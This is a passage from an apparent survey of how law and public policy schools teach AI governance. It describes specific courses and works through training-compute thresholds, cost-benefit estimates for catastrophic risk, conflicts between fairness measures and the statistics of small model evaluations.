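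Students also have to check whether a law will last. National Law Review reported in spring 2026 that the White House had released a framework urging Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. A president can't do this by executive order alone. Ferraro and Jaffer's students read SB 53 one week and a December 2025 executive order on a national AI policy the next, which is a good way to teach the difference between a statute and an executive order. Under the EU rules, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

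### Trials, bills and dice at Suffolk

Colarusso's course at Suffolk combines these methods in an unusual way. In the fall 2026 version, he uses most of the Monday class to take six cases from trial through appeal. Each case starts from a real lawsuit and departs from it once the class has caught up with events. Colarusso makes sure no case settles or ends before trial. Students take turns as attorneys, judges and jurors, and also debate AI bills as legislators. They need no technical background and no law courses beyond the standard first year.

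Colarusso's fall 2024 syllabus explains how the cases worked, though that version of the course had ten, including *Mobley v. Workday* and *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. Each case had four stages. Colarusso first introduced it and assigned a student to each side. The two students then submitted competing lists of the elements, witnesses and expected testimony, and argued over the differences. A quick trial followed, with classmates as the jury. The last stage was a more realistic appeal, in which each side had ten minutes before three student judges.

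At the second stage, a 20-sided die settled disputed points. Classmates voted on whether the opponent had the better argument, and the attorney had to reach a score equal to the number of votes for the opponent plus two. Colarusso then added a bonus of 0 to 10 to the attorney's roll for the strength of the argument. With eight votes for the opponent, the attorney needed a 10, which gave a 55% chance of success with no bonus and 80% with a bonus of 5. The die illustrates that a better argument improves the odds of winning in litigation but doesn't guarantee it.

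In weeks without a case to argue, students built AI tools at an estimated cost of less than $20 each. The 2026 goals include simple prediction models as well as text generators. In 2024, students could also question an AI about the court filings or rehearse before a simulated judge. Students who caught a substantive error by the AI got an advantage in their next simulation.

In 2024, Colarusso judged simulations by a negligence standard, comparing each performance with that of a reasonable student, so a student could win the case and still fail. But the simulations and the AI work were pass-fail, and 60% of the course grade came from a memo briefing an imaginary legislator on an AI bill. To earn top marks for usefulness, the memo had to suggest better wording for the bill. Yet the schedule set aside only about 3 of 26 class hours for debating bills, so students got far more practice at litigation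 than at the legislative work that decided most of their grade. The 2026 course keeps the memo but has fewer cases, which could leave more time for bills.

### A separate course or a week in every course

Easterbrook's 1996 objection to internet law applies most directly to a course that surveys one legal field after another. The phrase "the law of the horse" came from Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the University of Chicago Law School, who was proud that the school offered no such course. Easterbrook argued that a course collecting the many cases on horse sales, horse kicks and veterinary care would be shallow and would miss the principles that connect them. He also warned that lawyers who poorly understand a new technology are likely to write bad rules for it.

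Lessig began his reply with four constraints on behavior: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the way the world is built. Online, the architecture is software, which companies write and can change. A government can therefore regulate people indirectly by telling companies what to build, and a company can restrict people without any law. A student who studies the internet only as an occasional problem in contracts or torts might never learn this.

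For AI, both arguments are partly right. Six of Ferraro and Jaffer's thirteen classes mostly apply existing fields to new facts, and a torts professor could teach the boiler case. But SB 53 makes private companies write their own safety rules and report to a state emergency office, which no first-year course covers. Administrative law comes closest, but the American course is mostly about how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Lessig's point also applies well to AI, because a developer's choices in training determine much of what users can do with a model.

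Law360 Pulse reported that the law dean at the University of California, Berkeley, considers AI's effects too broad for isolated classes. Kaminski, Ohm and Selbst base their forthcoming *Artificial Intelligence Law, a Casebook* on the opposite premise, that AI law has developed enough for a lecture course with a final exam. The book grew out of a course that Ohm taught at Georgetown in 2023, and it puts cases, statutes and rules ahead of theory. A standard textbook would make it easier for a nonspecialist professor to take over the course.

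Johnson and Shen recommended doing both, starting with at least one introductory course and then adding AI to the rest of the curriculum. This order seems right. A separate course is easier to start, and its instructor only has to explain how models work once. Teaching AI in other courses would reach students who would never choose an AI elective, but it depends on many colleagues giving up time in courses that are already full.

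Suffolk University Law School teaches AI in a required course, but as a tool to use. Since 2025–26, all first-year students have had to complete a series of lessons on generative AI in Legal Practice Skills, according to the school's *Suffolk Law Partners with Hotshot for Required AI Course* (2025).

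## The public policy school course on AI

A policy school can teach how government should respond to AI, how government can use it, or both, as Harvard Kennedy School does. Alongside DPI-685, the governance course, the school offers DPI-681, in which Goel and Weinstein teach how generative AI changes the way society solves public problems in fields such as education and health care. The two subjects overlap because the governments that regulate AI also buy and use it.

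### Courses on governing AI

DPI-685 covers a very wide range of harms. Besides privacy and fairness, Harvard Kennedy School lists artificial general intelligence, AI that does research and development on its own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The course also treats evaluations as instruments of governance, which seems right. A law against releasing dangerous models does little until someone chooses the test and the passing score, and those choices are policy decisions. The list also includes labor markets, compute and philosophy, so most subjects probably get a class or two at most.

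Columbia University's course is a similar survey of AI policy problems and covers what governments have already tried (Columbia University, 2026). The instructor is a former director of the White House's National AI Office. All 25 places for fall 2026 were filled by mid-August.

In *Organizational Governance of Technology and AI*, Schiff and Shankar (2026) focus on companies. Their online course at Purdue University, POL 528, has no prerequisites. It starts with how firms invest in AI and organize their data, then covers soft law (voluntary standards and ethics codes), hard law (binding rules), internal controls, purchasing and audits. Each student picks a publicly traded company, acts as its head of AI governance and writes a 10-to-12-page strategy report for the board of directors. The outline, report and recorded presentation make up half the grade, and weekly quizzes and forum posts make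 up the rest.

A company's choices about what to buy and test can affect the public long before a regulator gets involved, so the subject belongs in a policy school. But a board mainly wants to know about risks to the company, and some of the worst harms from AI fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Although Schiff and Shankar want students to judge whether companies' efforts serve society and which policies would give companies better incentives, the report for the board, which counts most toward the grade, doesn't require this.

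### Courses on using AI in government

*Navigating the AI Frontier*, from the University of Arkansas Clinton School of Public Service, describes a course that Robert Richards taught there in spring 2026. Students discuss uses of AI such as summarizing thousands of emails or searching for duplicate state regulations, as Ohio did. They keep journals on new developments, start each class by showing one another tools they have found, and write a research paper on AI in an area such as public health. Their guide is *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick's popular book on working with AI. They also discuss ethics and risks, but the course is mostly about using AI, because Richards wants graduates to be able to lead an organization in using it effectively.

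*New Special Course Explores What It Means to Be an AI‑Ready Public* (McHugh, 2026) describes a summer 2026 course at the University of Colorado Denver that covers how to write policies on AI, prepare a program to use it and keep that use ethical. The interim dean, Chris Weible, said that public leaders don't need to be technology experts but do need to understand how AI affects policy, programs and public trust.

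Carnegie Mellon University's *Public-Sector AI Curriculum* is a set of four courses that other schools can use and adapt. One is surprisingly technical and teaches Docker and Kubernetes, tools for packaging and running software, alongside cost-benefit analysis. Another, *Generative AI* (Usdan, 2025), starts with using AI tools and then turns to their effects on society and how to govern them. Students can earn 35% of the grade in several ways, including by making a deepfake of the professor. One of the seven sessions covers liability, the EU AI Act, the White House's voluntary commitments and copyright, so a school that borrowed only this syllabus would teach students much more about using AI tools than about the rules for them.

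Government's own use of AI also needs governing. Schiff's (2025) *Technology, AI, and Ethics in Policy and Public Administration* (POL 526), an eight-week online course at Purdue, covers this, with classes on buying and auditing AI and on its use in health care, criminal justice and social services. The first reading, by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, is from 2002 but still useful. They argued that when software replaces caseworkers' judgment, discretion moves to the people who design the system.

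POL 528's readings include a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used health care algorithm treated patients' predicted costs as a measure of how sick they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm offered Black patients less extra care. An agency that buys such a system also adopts the vendor's definition of need, perhaps without knowing it.

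### What the policy toolkit adds

Policy schools were using most of their methods long before they offered AI courses. Claremont Graduate University's *Policy Design and Implementation* teaches the traditional skills of setting objectives, diagnosing problems and assessing what works, with the warning that AI may make many current policies obsolete.

Policy analysts usually begin by asking why the market won't solve a problem. With frontier models, much of the reason is externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. If a model helps a customer make a pathogen, the victims have no say in the sale. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, sees "huge externalities" in what AI labs do and considers the outcome without intervention almost certainly inefficient. Market failure is a less helpful idea when the government does the harm. For example,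 a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match violates someone's rights, which a change in prices wouldn't fix.

The analyst then chooses an instrument, such as a tax, a safety standard, a license, a subsidy or a duty to disclose. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would fall equally on a harmless weather model and a dangerous model of the same size. A rule that applies only above a set amount of training compute spares small developers but misses dangerous models trained with less. Economists often approach the choice between a tax and a limit with a result Martin Weitzman published in 1974. If harm rises steeply once an activity passes some point, a firm limit is safer than a tax, because a tax set slightly too low could let the activity go well past that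 point. Nobody knows where that point is for AI, or whether compute is the right thing to limit.

Implementation concerns whether an agency can carry out the policy. A licensing scheme for frontier models needs staff who understand safety tests, and the agency has to compete with AI companies to hire them. Officials also need to learn whether the scheme works. They would normally compare places or periods with and without the policy, but they have no outcomes to compare if the policy is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

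### Cost-benefit analysis of an unlikely catastrophe

In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst expresses a policy's costs and benefits in money and compares them. American agencies price safety with the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay, or give up in wages, for a small reduction in their risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

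In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a ten-year, $400 billion American program against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assume that the program lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit may not come until the end of the decade, Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion, well above the program's cost.

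The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Here is the same calculation with only the reduction in risk changed:

| Assumed reduction in risk (percentage points) | Discounted benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.2 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| 0.1 | $646 billion | $246 billion |
| 0.062 | $400 billion | 0 |
| 0.01 | $65 billion | −$335 billion |

The program breaks even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 0.062 percentage points, or 1 chance in 1,600. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, but their main support for the lower figure is a thought experiment in which the program prevents a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. This judgment may well be right, but no existing data can show that the correct figure is 0.1 rather than 0.01.

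Cheaper measures can be justified by a much smaller reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the AI part of the program would cost up to $10 billion. On the same assumptions, that part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 chance in 65,000.

Jones gets similarly sensitive results for AI alone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person. In Jones's main model, spending can reduce only half of the risk, and that half shrinks gradually as spending rises. If the risk is 1%, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

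In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate the risk from AI, even if that risk is at the low end of AI experts' estimates. However, no real program could promise to eliminate the risk completely.

The price of a life is also less reliable here than in road safety, because it comes from small risks to individuals and may not fit an event that kills most people at once. Testing programs one at a time also doesn't settle how much to do in total, since several programs that are each worth their cost may not all be worth paying for together. A student can still calculate the probability at which the recommendation changes, and then ask whether anyone can defend a probability above or below it.

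### The policy memo

A policy memo is a short document that recommends a decision to someone with the power to make it, such as an agency head or a state senator. The writer defines the problem, sets out a few options (usually including doing nothing), compares them on stated criteria and recommends one. In capstone projects, students write for a real client instead of an imagined reader.

Suppose a governor wants to know whether the state should make AI developers report accidents. The options might be no change, a voluntary scheme and a legal duty. The criteria might be how many serious accidents the state would hear about, what each option would cost and whether courts would uphold it. The student has to choose the criteria before choosing a favorite option, or the result is advocacy. The legal duty would probably do best on the first criterion and worst on the other two, so the student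 also has to explain how much each criterion matters.

In *The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Uhl, 2025), a course at the University of Chicago's policy school, an individual memo counts for 40% of the grade. Students must define the problem, assess existing policies, make a practical, evidence-based recommendation and plan how to measure whether it works. The last requirement is good because students have to decide in advance what failure would look like. One of the nine weeks is a memo workshop with peer review. Students in Baysal's (2026) seminar at Carleton University in Canada also make evidence-based recommendations.

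Schiff grades the POL 526 project more on the process than on the final product. The project has eight weekly steps worth ten points each, including a review of policy alternatives, an analysis of who has a stake in the problem, a recommendation and a risk assessment. Students earn the other 20 points by reviewing classmates' work. On five of the steps, the score is an average of classmates' ratings, which Schiff can adjust. The finished report of 10 to 12 pages counts no more than the one- or two-page proposal. This grading system rewards steady work, but a student could get a high grade with a weak final recommendation.

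AI can now draft a competent memo in minutes, and instructors have responded differently. Schiff bans inserting generated text and requires students to write in Google Docs, where the revision history is visible. Uhl allows AI tools if students document how and why they used them. Usdan has students co-write a policy editorial with AI for 20% of the grade. Schiff's rules preserve students' practice in writing, while Usdan's assignment gives them practice in directing and checking AI. Future analysts probably need both skills, but schools should be clear about which one an assignment grades.

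### How little law M.P.P. students learn

A policy recommendation can be economically sound and still be illegal, and many M.P.P. students get little training in spotting this. In *Law and Public Policy*, Kammerer and Estrella-Luna drew a geographically balanced random sample of 16 from 32 American M.P.P. programs. Using information from 2017 and 2018, they classified 747 courses (243 core and 504 elective), mainly by their catalog descriptions.

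One program had core courses that explicitly recognized courts as policy actors. Five others had core courses related to judges or case law, and ten had neither. Kammerer and Estrella-Luna found only one course with legal reasoning as an explicit goal. Programs that covered law mostly explained existing federal statutes and regulations, and seldom taught how people use litigation to change policy. By contrast, programs required two economics courses on average. Kammerer and Estrella-Luna recommend replacing some of the economics with teaching on how courts make policy, and adding that subject to NASPAA's accreditation guidelines.

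The data are about eight years old, and instructors may teach law that the catalog doesn't mention. Kammerer and Estrella-Luna also contradict themselves on one point, later writing that none of the courses explicitly framed courts as policymakers. Still, the overall pattern is clear enough to take seriously. Cutting economics would have a drawback, though, because students need it for the catastrophe calculation above.

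The gap has practical consequences for students who will work on AI statutes. A student might argue well for restricting election deepfakes in a memo, and the resulting law could still fail in court, as two California laws did in 2025. Another might advise a federal agency to regulate AI under an old statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the student must be able to judge whether the statute's wording covers AI. Even AI-governance courses can leave this out. The hard-law topic in POL 528 has one required reading, a Congressional Research Service overview, so students can complete the topic without reading a statute.

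Policy schools can teach the legal side of AI policy better. Henderson's (2024) Princeton course, *Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy*, is cross-listed with computer science and covers administrative, antidiscrimination and intellectual property law, along with new AI bills. Henderson has both a law degree and a doctorate, and many schools would struggle to find a similar instructor. An easier change would be to add a legal section to every memo, in which the student identifies the statute that gives the reader power to act, who could challenge the decision, and on what grounds.

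## Teaching machine learning to students without a technical background

AI-governance courses rarely require a technical background. DPI-685 at Harvard Kennedy School, POL 528 at Purdue and Colarusso's course at Suffolk all admit students without one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford course that law, computer science and two other departments offer jointly, also admits them. At the University of Virginia, where law and computer science students work in teams, the programming prerequisites apply to the computer science section. Goel and Weinstein recommend some programming experience for DPI-681, and students spend about $20 on access to commercial models for assignments. Students can instead take a shorter, less technical version.

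Instructors therefore have to teach the technology themselves, usually in one or two classes. In a winter 2025 course on AI governance at Stanford University, the introduction to machine learning was one optional, pre-recorded lecture from another course.

### What a technical class covers

Persily and colleagues' fall 2025 syllabus has a 90-minute lecture in the second week, "Technical Foundations," which is mainly about training. A language model starts as a huge set of random numbers, called parameters. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage of text, and a program measures the prediction's error, called the loss. The program then works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the loss, makes the changes and moves on to more text. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, and in pre-training, the longest stage, it can run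 through trillions of tokens.

The lecture also covers what developers do next. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as helpful answers. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and quantization stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Distillation matters for the law because a distilled model may be almost as capable as the original with far less training compute.

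The readings are a video by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a three-page explainer by Helen Toner, 75 pages by Stephen Wolfram on how ChatGPT works, and two short pieces on training models to give the answers people prefer. Toner's explainer suits a beginner, but one of the short pieces is a machine learning conference paper that most law students would probably find very hard after one lecture.

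Scaling and evaluations come up again later in the course. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters, data and compute. The syllabus schedules a well-known paper on them by Jared Kaplan and colleagues for November 10, nearly four weeks after the readings on compute thresholds. The opposite order would make more sense, because the case for compute thresholds depends on scaling laws. The lecture on evaluations covers whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It also covers data contamination, in which the test questions were in the model's training data, so a high score may reflect memorization more than ability.

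### How much compute a model took to train

A class can learn to estimate training compute in about ten minutes. For each token, a standard language model does roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections takes about four more. This gives a formula that researchers use widely:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

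A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the European Union's threshold. If the developer doubles the parameters and keeps the same data, the model crosses the threshold and the law treats it differently.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold, 10^25 | California threshold, 10^26 |
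|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 1.7 trillion | 10 trillion | 1.02 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

Students can compare the result with what the hardware can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 5,000 chips would need about 13 weeks to train the 200-billion-parameter model. Real training runs take longer because chips are sometimes idle while waiting for data. Heim and Koessler also estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming optimistic rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. So a company doesn't have to be very large to cross the European threshold.

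The formula covers only pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators count only this stage, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute and companies do it repeatedly. That advice suited the models of 2024 better than today's, since developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training. By contrast, SB 53 counts later modifications, and a recital in the EU AI Act suggests including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Students should therefore treat the formula's result as a minimum.

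### What training compute misses

In the lecture on American law, Persily and colleagues assign two papers that disagree about compute thresholds, one by Heim and Koessler and the other a 2024 essay by Sara Hooker. Hooker, who at the time led the research arm of Cohere, a language model developer, called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers, draws on the essay and suggests thresholds that change over time. Cohere has an interest in the debate because it might have to comply with laws that use such thresholds, but the technical objections are good.

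Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less meaningful every year. A model can also do better by working longer on each question after training, and the thresholds don't count that computation. Distillation can keep a capable model below a threshold. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times the training compute. The 100-billion-parameter model in the table could then perform like one trained with 3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It would still be legally below both thresholds, but at the top of that range it would match a model above both.

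Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to lower the loss, a lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but none of these links is reliable. They defend using it because regulators need a number they can get early. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. Measuring dangerous capabilities directly is more informative, but it's expensive and can't be done until there is a model to test. They would therefore use compute as an initial filter for which models regulators should look at, and evaluations to decide what the developers must do. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires extra risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

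They also argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. This does not hold if the developer changes methods, for example by distilling a larger model.

Hooker seems right that compute is a poor measure of danger, and Heim and Koessler seem right that it can still be a useful filter. Whether it is good enough for a particular law depends on what the law does to models above the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if a law only requires developers above a threshold to register, including a harmless model does little harm. A ban on releasing every model above the same threshold would need much better evidence.

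Even a good compute threshold needs adjusting. In the median projection of *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), 165 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10^26, which could be more than a small regulator can handle. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by the governor, recommended letting policymakers replace the metric as well as change the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that courts might treat training compute as a sign of risk even where no statute sets a threshold, which gives law students another reason to learn the arithmetic.

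### Why fairness measures conflict

Another calculation that works well in class is about present-day harms. Suppose a court uses a tool to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again, and applies it to two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 people will be arrested again, and in group B, 20 will. In both groups the tool catches 80% of these people, and 80% of its flags are correct. People who will not be arrested again are still four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though the equal rates make the tool seem fair.

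| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Not arrested again | 50 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The false-positive rate is the share of people *not* arrested again whom the tool flags anyway. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

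false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of the group arrested again (the base rate), v is the share of flags that are correct, and c is the share of people arrested again whom the tool flags. For group A, the false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If v and c are the same for both groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too.

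Students usually want to fix this, and the formula shows the tradeoffs. If group A's false-positive rate were cut to 5% and 80% of its flags were still correct, the tool would catch only 20% of that group's true cases. If the court instead accepted a 20% false-positive rate in group B and the tool still caught 80% of true cases there, only half of group B's flags would be correct. A different cutoff for each group could even out some of the errors, but discrimination law may well forbid this where the groups are racial. Persily and colleagues sensibly assign legal articles alongside the mathematics.

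The example resembles a real dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a tool with equal v and equal c for both groups would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

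Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in either group. People who do reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. A tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Even coming close to all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions, so better software won't solve the problem unless it reaches that accuracy.

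The theorem doesn't determine which kind of fairness matters most. A court might care most about false positives if a flag leads to jail, but if it leads to a place in a job program, missing people who need help could be worse. The base rates may also be misleading, because an arrest isn't the same as a crime. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents will have more arrests for the same behavior. A student who writes "the system must be fair to all groups" into a bill has left somebody else to choose which kind of fairness the system must meet.

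### How technical a course should be

The least technical option is to teach only concepts. *Artificial Intelligence for Future Presidents* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues) describes a Yale course for students who want to understand AI without becoming experts in building it. The instructors use analogies and demonstrations instead of programming and mathematics. This approach takes little time and doesn't put off students who dislike math, which matters for an elective.

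Students feel that they learn from such courses. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) reports on a nontechnical course at the University of Texas at Austin. At the end of the course, 145 participants rated their AI literacy both then and, from memory, before the course. The average rating was higher after the course on all ten questions, but participants may have underestimated what they knew beforehand.

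Self-ratings are weak evidence of what students know. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) describes a class in which students who rated their AI literacy higher tended to score lower on a short knowledge test (a correlation of −0.39). This may be chance, since the result wasn't statistically significant and the published figures imply only about a dozen students, but it doesn't support using self-ratings in place of a test.

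In *From Understanding to Creation*, Shehu (2026) argues against teaching only concepts, because students who never build or probe a model may struggle to tell fluent output from valid reasoning. Shehu's course at George Mason University has no prerequisites and enrolls up to 40 undergraduates at a time, most of them from outside science and engineering. Students repeat the same steps, from defining a problem to evaluating the result, with increasingly complex models. In the midterm, teams run an experiment on how well chatbots reason. They finish by building an AI tool and defending it before outside evaluators. Shehu found that students moved from intuitive descriptions to technically grounded designs. But the course's own instructor classified the students' work for the study, and the course takes a whole semester, which few law students could spare.

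Hands-on use of AI tools takes less time to teach. It fits into a short course such as Harvard Kennedy School's *The Science and Implications of Generative AI*, the less technical version of DPI-681, which combines it with lessons on how models work. Students who catch a model inventing a court case will probably remember it better than a warning in a lecture. But people can become skilled users without learning anything about how models are trained or tested. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) covers a 20-hour course for public servants in Brazil's Federal District, with one of its five classes on limitations, risks and ethics. The results it reports are gains in productivity, which are a reasonable goal for a government but little evidence of whether officials could judge a technical claim.

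Running an evaluation seems to be the exercise that best fits AI governance, because laws increasingly require developers to run them. Students can do a simple version without code. They choose a risk, write 100 test prompts, agree in advance on what counts as a failure, and score the model's answers independently. Usdan offers a red-teaming analysis, in which students try to make a model misbehave, as an alternative to the deepfake assignment. Stanford's technical governance lab is a more ambitious assignment.

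Running a small evaluation also teaches students how little a test with no failures proves. A model that fails 3% of the time will still pass all of 100 independent tests about 5% of the time. Zero failures in 100 tests are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 tests without a failure. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of prompts the students thought of. The exercise mainly requires class time and an instructor who knows enough about testing to criticize the students' designs.

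Some schools teach programming. In DPI-691M at Harvard Kennedy School, students spend ten four-hour classes on programming exercises about government and politics. The school argues that policymakers with first-hand experience of code and data are better prepared for questions about technology. University of Chicago's *Data and Programming for Public Policy* (2026) is for policy students with little or no programming experience. OsgoodePD's *Osgoode's legal information technology course focuses on hands-on learning* (2025) describes a Canadian law course in which students write small Python programs to improve access to justice. Georgetown University's *Data Science I* also covers machine learning, but it is a core course for a degree in data science and public policy.

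Programming is worth learning for students who want to analyze data or test models for an agency. The case for teaching it to other students has weakened, because AI tools can now write simple programs from a plain description. Forty hours of programming instruction is also more class time than a typical course on AI regulation has in total, and it may not cover neural networks at all.

There seem to be no measured results for lawyers at any of these levels, and most studies of professionals rely on self-ratings. *Making Transparency Advocates* (2024) found that professionals reported a better understanding of algorithmic transparency after a workshop. Shehu reports that librarians and other staff in a responsible AI course at New York University raised their self-rated understanding from about 4 to 6 out of 10. Tests can be less encouraging than self-ratings. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*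 (2025), trainees who included members of the Navy and people from community colleges improved on the quizzes after each unit, but not significantly on broader tests of AI literacy. Either the lessons didn't carry over or the broader tests measured something else.

The strongest evidence on officials is from Pakistan. *AI Education as State Capacity* describes an experiment that randomly assigned senior officials to AI workshops. Officials who took part became more willing to adopt AI and allocated more funding to digitization, and citizens rated their efforts more highly, especially on land disputes. Training in activism for AI fairness reduced all three. *Training Policymakers in AI* registers what looks like a related trial, with one workshop on AI's benefits, another on its harms, and an untrained control group. Teaching can evidently change what officials do, and the direction depends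 on what the teacher emphasizes. But spending more on digitization doesn't show that an official has learned to tell a good project from a bad one.

Enrollment numbers are even less informative. Apolitical (2026), a company that runs courses for governments, reports that nearly 200,000 public servants in Rwanda completed its introductory AI course after the government made it compulsory.

The right amount of technical teaching probably depends on the job students are preparing for. *Empowering responsible AI* (2024), from the US General Services Administration, describes separate training tracks for people who buy AI, those who lead agencies and set policy, and technical staff. A general course on AI governance could reasonably spend three classes on the technology: one on how training works, one on the compute and fairness calculations, and one on a small evaluation. That is more than many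 courses offer now, and it requires no programming.

### Mistakes that are easy to make

Nobody appears to have measured how often policy graduates make technical mistakes, but some are easy to make after a single lecture. People often confuse FLOP, which measures a total amount of computation, with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. The numbers are also too large for people to spot errors by intuition. Harvard Magazine's *How is Artificial Intelligence Being Taught at Harvard?* (2024), a journalist's account of an undergraduate course, put the training of a language model at 21.5 quintillion operations on 25,000 chips over three months or more. If those were A100s, they could finish that many operations in about three seconds. The intended number was probably 21.5 *septillion*, a million times larger, which would put the model above the EU's compute threshold rather than far below every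 threshold.

Using the wrong number of parameters in the formula can also change the legal answer. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the full parameter count, the formula gives 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold. With the correct count of 37 billion, it gives 3.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

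The phrase "95% accurate" also misleads people. Suppose a platform must remove election deepfakes and buys a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. If 1 upload in 100 is a deepfake, then among 10,000 uploads the detector will flag 95 deepfakes and 495 genuine videos, so only about 16% of its flags will be correct. If a law required the platform to remove flagged videos automatically, most of what it removed would be lawful speech. A student who had calculated this would probably add human review to the bill.

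Some mistakes come from a bad analogy. Harvard Magazine compared a model's training data to "a sort of relational database of human language and culture". A database keeps separate records, so an engineer can find and delete one person's entry. A trained model has no such records, and what it learned from one document may be spread across many parameters. A legislator who thinks of the model as a database might give people a right to have their data deleted from it, without asking whether the developer could comply short of retraining it. Persily and colleagues assign a paper on this problem, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, in their lecture on copyright and free speech.

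## Courses shared by law, policy and computer science students

Some universities teach law and policy students in the same class as computer science students, who can correct their misunderstandings about how a model works. The law students can help the computer science students read statutes.

### The case for a mixed class

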